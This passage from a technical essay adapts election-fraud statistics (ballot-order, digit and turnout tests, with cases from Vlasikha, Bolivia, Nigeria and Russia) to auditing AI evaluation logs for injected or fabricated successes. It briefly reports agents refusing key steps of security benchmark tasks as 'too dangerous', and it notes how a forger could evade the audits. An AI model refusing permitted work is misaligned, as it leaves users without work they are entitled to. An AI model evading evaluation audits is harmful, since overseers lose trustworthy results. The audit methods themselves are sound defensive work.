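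The correction ignores the possibility that several candidates at a station have tiny p-values at once. This makes the test more cautious, which suits an accusation of fraud. They note that Russian courts accept paternity tests with an error probability of one in a thousand, but prefer a stricter threshold for fraud, calling it certain only below one in a billion.

### The results

The table gives the corrected p-values for single candidates and the p-value of the whole-ballot test, which needs no correction for candidates. Each station had two bags.

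| Station | Ballots | Deliberate mixing | Bags with physical signs of tampering | Longest series | Number of series | Number of series, whole ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 437 | Yes | 2 | 10^-4.0 | 10^-4.3 | 0.3 |
| 213 | 256 | Not recorded | 1 | 10^-2.3 | 10^-4.5 | 10^-6.6 |
| 214 | 388 | No | 1 | 10^-9.8 | 10^-18.4 | 10^-37.6 |
| 215 | 473 | No | 0 | 0.16 | 10^-2.2 | 0.8 |
| 216 | 318 | Yes | 2 | 10^-3.6 | 10^-21.0 | 10^-29.9 |
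| 217 | 290 | Yes | 2 | 0.4 | 10^-2.6 | 10^-14.2 |
| 218 | 577 | No | 2 | 10^-10.9 | 10^-9.3 | 10^-13.4 |
| 219 | 355 | No | 1 | 10^-18.7 | 10^-20.2 | 10^-23.0 |
| 220 | 346 | No | Unclear | 10^-20.3 | 10^-30.1 | 10^-51.0 |

Five stations (214, 216, 218, 219 and 220) fall below 10^-9 on at least one of the single-candidate tests. In photographs and videos, bags or their seals look different after a night in the safe, which points to tampering with 11 of the 18 bags. Those 11 bags had held 1,479 ballots. Podlazov and Makarov conclude that the statistical and physical evidence agree at eight stations, seven of them fraudulent and one honest. Station 220 has the most extreme statistics, but its images are too poor to confirm or rule out tampering.

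The method in the companion paper is also meant to estimate who really won. It assumes that voters who support one candidate from a political camp are likely to support the camp's other candidates. For each candidate, it finds the share of every other candidate's voters who also marked that candidate, then adds up these shares. In an honest count, the sum should be roughly proportional to the candidate's own vote share. A pack of identical ballots disturbs the proportion, so the method removes such ballots until the candidates fit a straight line as well as possible. With the online votes added, the result is nine seats for the Communists, who officially won none, and six for United Russia, the ruling party.

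The estimates of how many ballots were fake are less reliable than the finding that some were. At station 216, the method removes about 105 ballots as fake, which leaves about 70 real voters who chose exactly the five official winners. Only six voters made that choice at station 215, which is larger, so the estimate of 105 is probably too low.

### What mixing does

Some commissions spread the ballots on a table and stirred them before the count, which Russian law neither requires nor forbids. At station 220, where nobody stirred them, the whole-ballot sequence had 20 series, while a random order would produce about 162. Stirring did little at station 216, which had 57 series instead of the 158 expected from a random order. After stirring, station 217 had 71 series, about half of the 139 that a perfect shuffle would give.

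That was enough to keep the longest-series test from detecting anything unusual at station 217. The longest series of marks for any winning candidate was 21, which is normal for someone with over 70% of the vote. The series-count test for single candidates gave a probability of about 0.25%. Only the whole-ballot test was decisive, with a probability of 5.9 × 10^-15.

A perfect shuffle would have made all orders of the ballots equally likely, so no order test would have worked. Podlazov and Makarov concede that falsifiers can easily evade any such test, but they think most don't bother because they are careless and expect no punishment.

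Order tests also miss fraud committed after the ballots are read. At station 215, officials credited two United Russia candidates with 20 and 16 more votes than the transcript contains. Calling the station "honest" therefore means only that nobody swapped its ballots.

### How well the argument holds up

Station 215 is a difficult case for the series-count test. One candidate there had 183 series, compared with 221 expected by chance. The corrected p-value is 0.62%, which is exceptional on the companion paper's scale and close to the 0.25% at station 217, where both bags showed signs of tampering. Podlazov and Makarov suggest that honest ballots may not be fully independent, because the box does not completely separate ballots from people who voted together. Their data support this more strongly than they mention, since ten of the 11 candidates at station 215 have fewer series than expected.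 These ten results are not independent evidence, though, because they come from the same ballots.

We can roughly allow for honest clustering by assuming that it reduced the expected number of series at each station by 17%, the largest shortfall at station 215. The expected number at station 220 would then fall from 173 to 144, and the 68 series observed there would still have a p-value of about 10^-16. The p-value for whole ballots at station 217 would stay below one in a million. At station 212, the largest shortfall for a single candidate is 24%, and the same allowance raises that candidate's p-value from 10^-5.1 to over 10%. The evidence against station 212 is therefore mainly its bags.

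The whole-ballot test didn't help at station 212 either at first, giving a p-value of 0.3 despite the physical signs on both bags. Podlazov and Makarov then noticed that the candidate of the small Liberal Democratic Party had come sixth there, but last or second to last at the other stations in the district. They guessed that the falsifiers had marked him on some ballots, as sabotage or disguise, and changed the test to look for ballots with marks only for the station's six leading candidates. The changed test gave a p-value of 6.2 × 10^-5.

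A test adjusted to fit the data is hard to interpret. Correcting for two versions of the test at nine stations multiplies the p-value by 18, which still leaves it at only 0.1%. But we don't know how many other versions would have been tried if this one had failed. The companion paper has a more formal rule for recognising such mixed packs, based on how many ballots differ slightly from the most common one. Only station 212 meets it, but the runner-up is station 215, so the rule can at best classify fraud that another test has already found.

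Having only one honest station is a more serious limitation, because a single pass is compatible with almost any rate of false alarms. The whole-ballot test could not have flagged station 215. Only one ballot there had marks for all five of the station's own leaders, so the transcript could not have had more than the three series it had. The rarity of such ballots, rather than their order, is evidence in favor of station 215. The version adjusted for station 212 is a better check, because 174 ballots at station 215 match its definition, and it gives an unsuspicious 0.16. More transcripts from honest counts would show how much real ballots cluster, and Podlazov and Makarov ask for such data.

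Order tests cannot rule out voting under orders. Vlasikha is a military town, and a unit whose members all vote as instructed on the same day would produce a long series of identical, genuine ballots. In the companion paper, Podlazov and Makarov describe stations 214 and 218 as having many voters who depend on the authorities, and at station 218, 73% of the ballots date from the first day. Two facts count against this explanation. Online voting also shows signs of pressure, with a rush on Friday morning and at lunchtime, yet two Communists were among the top five online in every district. And orders to vote would not explain why the bags looked different in the morning, so this physical evidence distinguishes swapped ballots from obedient voting better than the tiny p-values do.

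That evidence comes from people with a stake in the result. Makarov is a voting member of the town's election commission. All 14 Communist candidates, none of whom won a seat, helped collect the evidence and transcribe the counts, along with five observers and two commission members. A dishonest transcriber could rearrange ballots without changing any total, so agreement with the official totals would not show that the order is right. A more likely problem is that people who had seen a suspicious transcript then looked for signs of tampering in blurred images. The study describes no blind assessment of the bags by someone who hadn't seen the transcripts.

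Podlazov and Makarov report that the first court to consider the full evidence refused to hear witnesses and found that "no evidence of significant irregularities was presented". The appeal court ruled the statistics and the images inadmissible, and the higher courts, including the Supreme Court, upheld the decision. Because no judge examined the calculations, the rulings are weak evidence about whether they are right. The bags and the official surveillance videos no longer exist, but Podlazov and Makarov offer the observers' recordings on reasonable request, so an outsider could still transcribe the counts again and check the order of the ballots.

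## Running the order tests on an evaluation log

To use the Vlasikha tests on a log, an auditor codes each success as 1 and each failure as 0. The tests assume that every entry has the same chance of being a 1, which is roughly true of a pile of ballots but rarely of a list of tasks.

### A block of injected successes

Suppose a log has 400 runs. Of these, 340 are a model's real attempts at tasks of similar difficulty, and 187 of them (55%) succeeded. Somebody invented the other 60, all successes, and pasted them in as one block. This raises the pass rate to 247 out of 400, or 61.75%.

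The block makes the longest series at least 60. With p = 0.6175 and q = 0.3825, the bound on the p-value is

[1 + 0.3825 × 340] × 0.6175^60 ≈ 4 × 10^-11

If the forger had shuffled the rows, the longest series would typically be about 11, as in an honest log with the same pass rate. But the test can detect much smaller blocks if their rows stay together. Adding a block of 15 successes to the 340 honest runs gives a p-value of about 3%, although it raises the pass rate by less than two percentage points.

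The series-count test, which was the more powerful one at most Vlasikha stations, does worse here. The log would have about 169 series, compared with 190 expected by chance, a shortfall of only two standard deviations. The shortfall is small because the block takes up just 15% of the log, whereas the suspect bags at several Vlasikha stations held more than half of the ballots.

### An honest log that fails both tests

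A log that nobody has tampered with might list 200 easy tasks, which the model solves 95% of the time, followed by 200 hard ones, which it solves 15% of the time. The overall pass rate would be 55%. In a random order, 400 runs with this pass rate would form about 199 series. This log would have about 72, because successes mostly follow successes in the first half and failures mostly follow failures in the second. The shortfall is more than 12 standard deviations, and the p-value is about 10^-37, which is smaller than the p-value for any single candidate at Vlasikha.

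The longest-series test fails too. The easy half typically contains a series of about 50 successes, for which the bound is 2 × 10^-11. The log with 60 invented runs has about the same bound, so a stricter threshold would not help.

### Why honest logs are out of order

Many benchmarks group their tasks by subject or source, and a model may be weak at a whole subject or refuse it. When Dubois and colleagues investigated low scores on computer security challenges, they found that agents had declined to carry out key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". If the tasks that provoke such refusals are next to each other, they produce a series of failures.

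The order in which runs finish is even less random. Inspect works on up to 11 runs at once by default and saves each as it finishes. An agent may solve a task within minutes or keep working until it reaches a limit. In an extreme case, an evaluator starts 100 runs together, and the 50 successes take ten minutes each while the 50 failures take an hour. The runs then form two series in order of completion, instead of the roughly 51 expected in a random order.

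Technical faults also come in clusters. A network outage or a broken tool can spoil every run in progress. A cache, which stores a model's answers and returns them when a request is repeated, can turn one lucky success into several.

Finally, a log may combine files from different sessions. UK AISI gives the example of an evaluator who resumes a failed evaluation with fewer simultaneous connections, in case too many had caused the failure. Fewer connections should not affect the score, but a higher token limit might, and the pass rate would then jump where the two files meet. Inspect can export the settings of each log to a separate file, so an auditor can compare them line by line.

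### Late-counted votes in Bolivia

In 2019, a dispute about the order of a vote count helped bring down Evo Morales, the president of Bolivia. He was standing for re-election and needed a lead of ten percentage points to avoid a second round. On election night, with about 84% of the preliminary count complete, he led by 7.87 points. The electoral authority then published nothing for almost a day, and when it resumed, his lead was just over ten points. The Organization of American States (OAS), which was observing the election, called the change in trend "drastic and hard-to-explain". Three weeks later, its auditors reported an improbable trend in the last 5% of the count, along with other problems. On the same day, the military asked Morales to resign, and he then fled to Mexico.

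Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, show that an honest count would have produced much the same pattern. Voters chosen by lot counted the ballots at each voting booth and filled in a tally sheet, which an operator on site photographed and sent to the electoral authority. Booths where voters had less education favoured Morales, and their counters also had less education and tended to take slightly longer. Nearly all the sheets arrived within a few hours, so even a small delay could change a booth's place in the reporting order. At the busiest time, a ten-minute delay moved a booth from the 36th to the 46th percentile. Morales's average margin rose from near zero early in the evening to about 40 points at the end, but the trend was much flatter once the analysis allowed for education, region and how rural the area was.

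The interruption added a sudden jump. Staff had to verify each photograph before adding it to the count, and they stopped overnight while new photographs kept coming in. The next day, the system gave them the waiting sheets in random order. Idrobo and colleagues explain the effect with 100 imaginary sheets, on which the incumbent's share rises steadily from 10% on the first to about 60% on the last. If staff verify the first 50 in order and then draw the rest at random, the share jumps from about 35% on the 50th sheet to an average of about 47% on the next one. (The paper gives 25% and 42.5%, which do not follow from its assumptions.)

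Part of the late break in the data from Bolivia's 2019 election came from errors in the OAS's analysis. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* defended the OAS on the grounds that the break "strains credulity". The final OAS report placed a jump at 95% of the preliminary count, but the jump disappeared when Idrobo and colleagues used a smoothing method that works properly at the edges of the data. The report also described a steep rise at the end of the official count, which vanished when the times were put in the right order. The analyst had sorted them as text, which put 7:01 p.m. directly after 7:01 a.m. According to CEPR's *Major Coding Error Reveals Another Fatal Flaw in OAS Analysis*, an economist at that Washington think tank noticed the mistake after the OAS's consultant released his data.

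*Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Escobari and Hoover, 2020) compares booths that reported before and after the interruption, using a 2016 referendum as reference data, and still finds statistically significant fraud. *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia* (Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez, 2024) replies that one of the jumps Escobari and Hoover attribute to fraud also appears at the same point in the count of the 2016 referendum, a vote nobody disputes.

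The two sides also disagree about why, even within the same building, Morales did slightly better at booths that reported later. Idrobo and colleagues attribute this to differences in education, since Bolivia assigns voters to booths by surname and surnames are linked to ethnicity. In the published version of their study, Escobari and Hoover object that Idrobo and colleagues have no data on education at individual booths. The objection is fair, but the trend lasted the whole evening, so it is poor evidence of tampering during the interruption.

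None of this proves that the election was clean, as Idrobo and colleagues acknowledge. European Union experts found results forms on which votes for Morales's party had increased during tabulation, and two quick counts by outside groups put his lead at about five points. That evidence has to be judged without relying on the late-vote trend.

### Comparing runs of the same task

Idrobo and colleagues ask two questions about each alleged anomaly: whether it is a fact, and whether it is anomalous. For an evaluation log, the auditor can answer the second by comparing each run with other runs of the same task. The procedure has four steps:

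1. Sort the runs by start time, so that quick runs no longer come first. Convert all times to one time zone, and make sure that the software sorts them as times and not as text. Put runs with identical start times in random order, as Idrobo and colleagues did with tally sheets, only 8% of which had a time of their own.
2. Give each run a score, which is its outcome (1 or 0) minus the pass rate of the same task in its other repeats. A success on a task that the model failed in every other repeat scores 1. A success on a task that it always solves scores 0.
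3. Add up the scores in every stretch of, say, 40 consecutive runs, and note the highest total. The auditor has to choose the length of the stretch before looking at the outcomes.
4. Shuffle the outcomes among comparable runs, meaning runs of the same task with the same model version and settings. Recompute the highest total, and repeat this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of all these logs, including the real one, whose highest total is at least as high as the real one's.

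Shuffling outcomes within each task preserves the task's difficulty, so the position of easy and hard tasks in the log cannot cause a false alarm. If nobody tampered and conditions stayed the same, each of a task's outcomes was equally likely to come from any of its repeats. The same shuffling also gives a p-value for the longest series or the number of series. With 9,999 shuffled logs, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 10,000, so an auditor who has to correct for many tests may need more shuffles.

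The second step needs a reliable way of matching tasks. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* explains that the viewer normally lists each repeat of the whole task set in turn, but can also group the repeats of each task. If the tasks have no identifiers, Inspect numbers them. If somebody then reorders the tasks between two sessions, number 17 may refer to different problems in the two files. Inspect issues a warning if the evaluator used Inspect's own shuffling function, but otherwise it may give no warning. The auditor should therefore match the text of the tasks as well as their numbers.

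### What the comparison can and cannot detect

An example log has 40 tasks with ten repeats of each, and the model attempts every task once before starting the next repeat. As before, half the tasks are easy, with a 95% pass rate, and half are hard, with a 15% pass rate. Somebody replaces all 40 runs of the sixth repeat with invented successes, which raises the overall pass rate from 55% to 59.5%.

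Each hard task now has an average of 2.35 successes in ten repeats, one of them invented. If we shuffle the outcomes within each task, the chance that all 20 hard tasks have a success in the sixth repeat is at most about 0.235^20, or 3 × 10^-13. The auditor did not know which repeat to suspect, so we multiply this bound by ten. The easy tasks provide almost no evidence, because most of their runs succeed anyway. For the same reason, the 20 invented runs on those tasks gain the forger only about one extra success.

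The test has less power with fewer repeats. Suppose the forger replaces only five runs, all on hard tasks. With ten repeats, about 1 in 1,400 shuffles would put successes in all five places. With two repeats, about four of the five tasks will have one success and one failure, and the chance rises to 1 in 16. Both probabilities would be higher if we counted every place where such a block could occur.

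If each task has only one run, as in the honest log with 200 easy and 200 hard tasks, the auditor can't shuffle runs within a task. The auditor could instead shuffle within groups of equally difficult tasks, but would need reference data, such as a similar model's earlier results, to form the groups. Using the log itself to judge difficulty would be circular, because invented successes make the affected tasks look easy.

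Even ten repeats don't help if the evaluator ran them back to back. A block of 60 successes could cover all ten repeats of six tasks. Those tasks have no failures left, so every shuffled log contains the same block and the p-value is 100%. The same happens whenever someone falsifies every repeat of a task, however far apart the runs are.

A small p-value after this procedure means that success depended on when a run took place as well as on the task. Outages and changes to the model can still cause that. The auditor should look for error messages such as "command not found" near the suspicious stretch and check whether the settings changed there. The direction of the anomaly also helps identify the cause. An outage normally causes failures, so it does not explain why a model suddenly solved 20 hard tasks in a row. A higher token limit or an answer key left in the test environment might explain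 it.

### Near-identical transcripts

The fake ballots at Vlasikha were suspicious both because they came together and because they were so alike. In a log, the equivalent of such similar ballots is a set of runs with nearly identical transcripts. A forger who needs 60 convincing successes may copy a few real ones and change some words, which would get past a search for exact duplicates. Unlike the order tests, a search for similar transcripts still works after someone has shuffled the rows.

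The auditor compares every pair of repeats of the same task, which makes 45 pairs for a task with ten repeats, or 1,800 for 40 such tasks. A simple way to measure similarity is to calculate the share of five-word sequences that two transcripts have in common. The comparison should cover only what the model wrote, because the instructions are the same in every run. Inspect stores large or repeated pieces of text once and replaces them with references, so the auditor has to restore the full text before comparing transcripts.

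There is no universal threshold for suspicion. Near-identical transcripts can have several honest causes:

- Some evaluators choose settings that remove most of the randomness from the model's output. All the repeats of a task will then tend to look alike, including the failures.
- A cache returns the same answer word for word, and almost instantly. This is not forgery, but if one stored answer supplies five repeats, the log contains one attempt that counts five times, and the pass rate is less certain than the number of runs suggests.
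- Short answers leave little room for variety. If a question has four options and the model gives only a letter, at least two of any five valid answers must be identical.

The most useful comparison is therefore with the other repeats of the same task. If two long transcripts share most of their wording while the other 44 pairs have little in common, the auditor should ask for the original exchanges with the model. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that ended in an error. A laboratory that expects an audit can configure it to keep them all.

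A forger can avoid this check by running the model again until it succeeds, since each new success will have its own wording.

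## Digit tests on counts and reported scores

An auditor without a transcript or log may still have a list of totals, such as one candidate's votes at every polling station. Digit tests check whether the digits in such a list look like the result of counting. The simplest tests need only the totals, so they are popular with bloggers as well as researchers. The three main tests assume different kinds of tampering.

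| Test | Honest totals | Tampering it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Each digit from 0 to 9 ends about 10% of the totals | Someone writes down invented totals |
| Second digit | Low digits are slightly more common than high ones | Someone adds or removes votes where a candidate is strong |
| Whole percentages | Whole percentages are no more common than chance predicts | Someone adjusts totals to reach a round target |

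### Why honest totals have even last digits

Each last digit occurs once among the numbers from 340 to 349. If a polling station is about equally likely to report any of these numbers, each last digit has about a 10% chance. A total of 340 may be slightly more likely than 349, which favours low digits. But in ranges where higher totals are more common, 249 may be slightly more likely than 240, which favours high digits, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

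Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, prove that last digits are nearly uniform if the distribution of totals falls to about zero at both ends and is close to a straight line over every stretch of ten or so numbers. They also simulate eight types of distribution and find that last digits can be uneven if the totals have a standard deviation below about 10, if many totals are very small, or if many pile up at a fixed maximum.

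People who invent numbers rarely reproduce this evenness. In one experiment that Beber and Scacco describe, 458 students each wrote down 25 random digits. They preferred 1, 2 and 3, and 70% of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which would happen only 8% of the time if the digits were random. Similar biases appeared in experiments that paid people to be random.

The US Office of Research Integrity found unevenly distributed last digits in three cases of suspected research fraud. Other data from the same cases had evenly distributed last digits. Each researcher admitted wrongdoing, though one later withdrew the admission. Such cases can't show how often invented data pass the test, because they don't include undetected fraud.

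### Sweden, Nigeria and Senegal

Beber and Scacco first tried their test on Sweden's 2002 parliamentary election, which nobody suspected of fraud. Across 5,976 wards, the digits 0 to 9 appeared about equally often as the last digit of the vote counts for two large parties, the numbers of registered voters and the total votes.

Beber and Scacco then examined handwritten result sheets from about 2,650 polling stations in Plateau state in Nigeria's 2003 presidential election. Far too many numbers ended in 0. The p-value was about 1% for the ruling party's votes and below 0.01% for the main opposition party's votes, the registered voters and the total votes. When they tested each of the 204 wards separately, almost three times as many wards as expected had a p-value of 5% or less.

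Wards with suspicious digits did not have more addition errors than other wards. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that tired officials rounded the totals but not the votes for each party, because such sheets would often fail to add up. Beber and Scacco suggest instead that officials chose a round total first and then invented party votes to match it.

The tiny p-values depend mainly on an excess of numbers ending in 0. Without those numbers, the p-value rises to about 11%. People in the laboratory experiments mostly avoided 0 as a last digit. The Nigerian sheets also lacked the shortage of repeated digits that the experiments predicted, so the test found something wrong with the sheets, but not the predicted pattern.

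Senegal's 2000 presidential election, which led to a peaceful change of government, was much less controversial than its disputed election of 2007. In 2000, the last digits gave p-values of 45% for the winner and 80% for the other columns. In 2007, the p-values were 0.1% and 0.2%, and 0 was again the most common last digit. If Senegalese officials just liked round numbers, the excess of zeros should have appeared in both years.

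### Whole percentages in Russia

An official who has to deliver a turnout of 70% can adjust the number of ballots until the percentage matches. *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov, 2014) looked for such adjustments in seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012. It counted the polling stations where turnout or the leading candidate's share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. Each percentage has about a 1 in 10 chance of being that close, so at least one of the two should be that close at about 1 − 0.9² = 19% of stations.

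This estimate is too simple for small stations. With exactly 100 registered voters, for example, turnout is always a whole percentage. Kobak and colleagues therefore simulated each election 10,000 times. They kept the size of every station and let each simulated voter decide independently, with probabilities equal to the station's reported turnout and vote share.

In 2000 and 2003, the actual number of stations with whole percentages was within the normal range of the simulations. From 2004 on, it was higher than in any of the 10,000 simulations. The excess was usually around 1,000 out of about 95,000 stations, but it was almost 2,000 in 2008.

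Honest rounding is unlikely to explain the Russian excess of whole percentages. Officials entered only numbers of ballots on the forms, and the number that gives a whole percentage is usually not round. At a station with 974 registered voters, a turnout of 70% means 682 voters. Leaving out stations with round ballot counts reduced the excess only slightly, and percentages ending in a half, such as 70.5%, were no more common than expected. The Russian result is therefore stronger evidence of manipulation than the Nigerian zeros.

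### The second digit and Benford's law

Benford's law describes the first digits of numbers that span several orders of magnitude, such as the populations of cities. About 30% of such numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. An investment that doubles every year shows why. Its first digit is 1 for a full year as it grows from $100 to $200, but 9 for only about two months as it grows from $900 to $1,000.

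The law fails for the first digits of vote counts because polling stations tend to be of similar size. If most stations have about 1,000 voters and a candidate gets 40% to 60% of them, nearly all that candidate's totals begin with 4 or 5. Mebane therefore used the second digit, for which the law gives the probability of digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/(10 + d)) + log₁₀(1 + 1/(20 + d)) + … + log₁₀(1 + 1/(90 + d))

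This falls from 12.0% for 0 to 8.5% for 9, with a mean of 4.187.

*Election Forensics* (Mebane, 2006) argues that real vote counts often follow this pattern because support for a candidate varies from place to place and voters make occasional mistakes. In its simulations, adding as little as two or three percent to a candidate's totals where the candidate was already strong could trigger the test, but adding votes at a moderate number of randomly chosen places did not.

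He also applied the second-digit test to the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where many people lost their votes because of defective ballots. After correction for 124 tests, none of the results was significant, even in two counties with many spoiled ballots, so the test did not detect the lost votes.

### The dispute over the second-digit test

Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, argue that the test is about as reliable as tossing a coin. They simulated two-candidate elections and flagged a candidate's totals if the mean second digit differed significantly from 4.187. With districts of varying size, the test flagged 57 of 170 sets of fair totals (34%). After they moved an average of 15% of the loser's votes to the winner, it flagged 68 of 170 sets (40%). If half of all elections were fraudulent, a flag would raise the probability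 of fraud to only 54%.

In his reply, *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, Mebane (2011) agrees that a mean different from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud. But he objects that the simulations used normal distributions, which generally don't follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. Many of the simulated districts were also much larger than real precincts.

The real elections in the critique are therefore more informative than the simulations. In 2004, Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled a presidential runoff after testimony that the election commission had added over a million nonexistent votes. The mean second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in the fraudulent vote and 4.39 in the much cleaner rerun, so the fraudulent vote fitted the law better. However, the figures cover only 755 counties, so chance alone typically moves the mean by about 0.10. Neither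 result is significant at the 5% level, so the test missed the fraud but did not clearly flag the rerun. Mebane also objects that counties are too large for this test.

That objection does not apply to the second Ukrainian example, which uses precincts. In the 2007 parliamentary election in Donetsk, officials moved between 100,000 and 160,000 votes from the Party of Regions to its Socialist allies. The moved votes made up as much as 80% of the Socialists' total, yet the Socialists' mean second digit was an unremarkable 4.08. The Party of Regions lost only 5% to 10% of its votes, but its mean second digit was 3.66, about nine standard errors below 4.187.

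Deckert and colleagues trace this low mean to the size of the precincts, which has nothing to do with fraud. Where the Party of Regions won between 100 and 1,000 votes, its mean second digit was 4.43, but in 530 larger precincts it was 1.00. Most of those larger totals were probably only a little over 1,000, so their second digit was usually 0, 1 or 2.

Later work has not resolved the test's problems. Mack (2016), in *The Fingerprints of Fraud*, added simulated fraud to the results of Canada's 2008 election and found that the second-digit test detected only very specific types of manipulation. Hicken and Mebane report that second digits are also affected by the drawing of district boundaries and by strategic voting, in which supporters of a weak candidate switch to a stronger one. They now recommend comparing the digits with those expected from the margins between the candidates, so totals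 alone are no longer enough for the test.

### Why real ballots and real runs pass

If someone adds 60 ballots at every station, a total of 347 becomes 407 and still ends in 7. Adding 63 ballots turns every final 7 into 0, every 8 into 1 and so on, but each digit remains as common as before. This holds even if the number of added ballots varies, as long as it does not depend on the last digit of the honest total. The packs of fake ballots at Vlasikha would therefore have left ordinary last digits, no matter how many stations had received them.

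Dropping failures from an evaluation log has even less effect, since the number of successes stays the same. If a laboratory repeats tasks until the model succeeds, or publishes the best of three evaluations, every total still comes from real counting. The whole-percentage test could catch such tampering only if the laboratory stopped at a round score, and a laboratory that wants to exceed 90% has no reason to stop at exactly 90.0%.

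Digit tests are therefore mainly useful against people who make up totals, and even they can avoid detection. In *Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, a report for the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, Bochsler, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2018) warn that a skilled forger can always produce numbers that pass a known set of tests. They cite Russian results in which both the second and the last digits fitted their expected means almost perfectly, a fit that Kalinin and Mebane interpreted as a deliberate signature of the forgers. A few lines of code could give invented benchmark totals random last digits.

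### Why AI scores have unusual digits

The fixed number of tasks that makes some scores impossible also limits the last digits of the others. With 200 questions and one run each, every question is worth half a percentage point, so all scores to one decimal place end in 0 or 5. With 198 questions, every possible score from 65.2% (129 correct) to 74.7% (148 correct) ends in 2 or 7. The auditor should therefore convert percentages back into numbers of successes before testing the last digit.

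The last digits of success counts can also be uneven, because scores cluster. For example, a model might always solve 127 of the 198 questions, never solve 35 and have an even chance on each of the remaining 36. It would average 145 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 3. Even without any tampering, about 13% of its totals would end in 5 and only 7% in 0. If an auditor collected 290 such totals, a last-digit test at the 5% level would have about an 80% chance of raising a false alarm.

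Comparing different models doesn't necessarily solve this problem. If the leading models all solve between 94 and 98 tasks out of 100, their totals can end only in 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8. Benford's law is even less suitable, since totals between 129 and 148 have a second digit of 2, 3 or 4 whether or not the laboratory injected or dropped runs.

The simulations that Kobak and colleagues used can allow for the size of each benchmark, but they assume that successes are independent and equally likely. This assumption is cautious for elections, where families and neighbours vote alike and real totals vary more than simulated ones. But AI totals can vary less than simulated ones, because a model may solve the same tasks in every run. If a model scores exactly 70% on a 200-task benchmark in each of ten runs, the simulation gives each score about a 1 in 2 chance of being a whole percentage, and all ten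 about a 1 in 1,000 chance, so the test would flag a log that no one had tampered with.

Evaluation software also removes most opportunities for the fraud that a last-digit test can detect. The software calculates the total from the outcomes of the runs, so a forger who changes individual runs still gets a correctly calculated total. Only someone who types a number into a table or edits the total by hand has to invent a last digit.

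### How many counts a last-digit test needs

The usual last-digit test is a chi-square test. For each digit, the auditor takes the observed and expected number of totals ending in that digit, squares the difference, and divides by the expected number. The auditor then adds up the ten results. A sum above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level.

Suppose that 0 and 5 each end 15% of the totals instead of 10%, and the other eight digits share the rest equally, with 8.75% each. The size of this departure is

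2 × 0.05² / 0.10 + 8 × 0.0125² / 0.10 = 0.0625

For 80% power, 0.0625 times the number of totals must be about 15.65, so the test needs about 250 independent totals.

A typical model report has far fewer scores. If it gives one score on each of 20 benchmarks, the power is about 9%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. Even the NIST study of 22 models on three benchmarks would provide only 66 totals, for a power of about 23%. Including scores that a laboratory copied from its competitors' reports would lengthen the list, but it wouldn't help detect whether the laboratory invented its own.

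These figures assume that the preference for 0 and 5 affects the whole list. If only half of the totals are invented and show it, the excess is half as large and the test needs four times as many totals, or about 1,000. Whole-percentage tests also need long lists. Among Russia's 95,000 polling stations, the number with whole percentages typically varies by about 120 through chance, so an excess of 1,000 was unmistakable. Among 100 scores, the same proportional excess would be a single score, while the chance variation would be about four.

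A test that only compares 0 and 5 with the other digits would need about 125 totals instead of 250. But the auditor has to choose this test in advance. Bochsler and colleagues warn against testing for zeros and fives only after noticing them.

### Where a digit test might still help

Digit tests are most promising for human grading. Suppose a company pays people to judge a model's answers in batches of several hundred and to enter by hand how many were acceptable. A grader who skips the work has to invent a total for each batch. If a quarter of these totals end in 0 and the other final digits are equally common, a chi-square test needs only about 63 batches for 80% power. Testing each grader separately keeps honest graders from diluting the evidence, but it requires a correction for the number of graders.

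Individual marks are less suitable for the last-digit test than totals, because honest graders often prefer round numbers. On a scale from 0 to 100, they often choose 70 or 75 over 73, so an excess of zeros and fives is normal. The auditor would need reference data for comparison, such as marks that trusted graders gave to the same answers. Even with totals, detection may depend on how the forger invents them. In Mack's laboratory experiment, people who falsified election results by hand used many different strategies, and the last-digit test caught some strategies more easily than others.

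An auditor could also test the last digits of token counts, since a log has one count for every run and they often vary by thousands. A forger who types them in may favour round numbers. In the earlier example of a log with 400 runs, 60 of them invented, a quarter of the invented token counts might end in 0. A test on all 400 would flag the log only about 14% of the time, because the genuine runs dilute the excess of zeros. Testing the 60 suspicious runs alone would raise the power to nearly 80%, but the auditor would need a reason to suspect those runs before looking at their digits.

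When the original logs no longer exist, digit tests can sometimes detect invented numbers in hand-copied tables. If someone filled hundreds of gaps with guesses, the last digits might show it, provided the auditor tests counts and not rounded percentages. The addition check from Nigeria also helps, because an excess of round totals is easier to explain by honest rounding if the totals don't match the numbers beside them. If the logs exist, comparing the table with them is far more reliable than testing its digits.

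## Turnout, vote share and the spread of results

Digit tests check each total separately, and totals stuffed with real ballots pass them. Tests on turnout and vote share compare many polling stations with one another. They can detect this kind of stuffing because added ballots change both turnout and vote share. But they depend on an assumption about how turnout and support are related in an honest election, and researchers still dispute that assumption.

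### What stuffing does to the pattern

In the earlier example, 500 of the station's 1,000 registered voters voted, half of them for candidate A. Adding 200 ballots for A raises turnout to 70% and A's share to 64.3% (450 of 700 ballots). Adding 500 raises turnout to 100% and A's share to 75%, the limit for stuffing alone. To report a unanimous vote, the forger also has to remove the other candidates' 250 ballots.

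An analyst can plot each station as a point, with turnout on one axis and A's share on the other. If the stations are free of fraud and broadly alike, the points form a round cloud. If someone stuffs some of the boxes by varying amounts, the cloud grows a tail towards the corner where both figures are 100%. A single station with 70% turnout and a 64.3% share for A is unremarkable, so the test needs a large number of stations. Some of them must also be free of fraud, because adding 200 ballots at every station would move the whole cloud without changing its shape much.

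### The model of Klimek and colleagues

Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, turned this picture into an estimate of how many stations had stuffed boxes. They simulate each station as follows:
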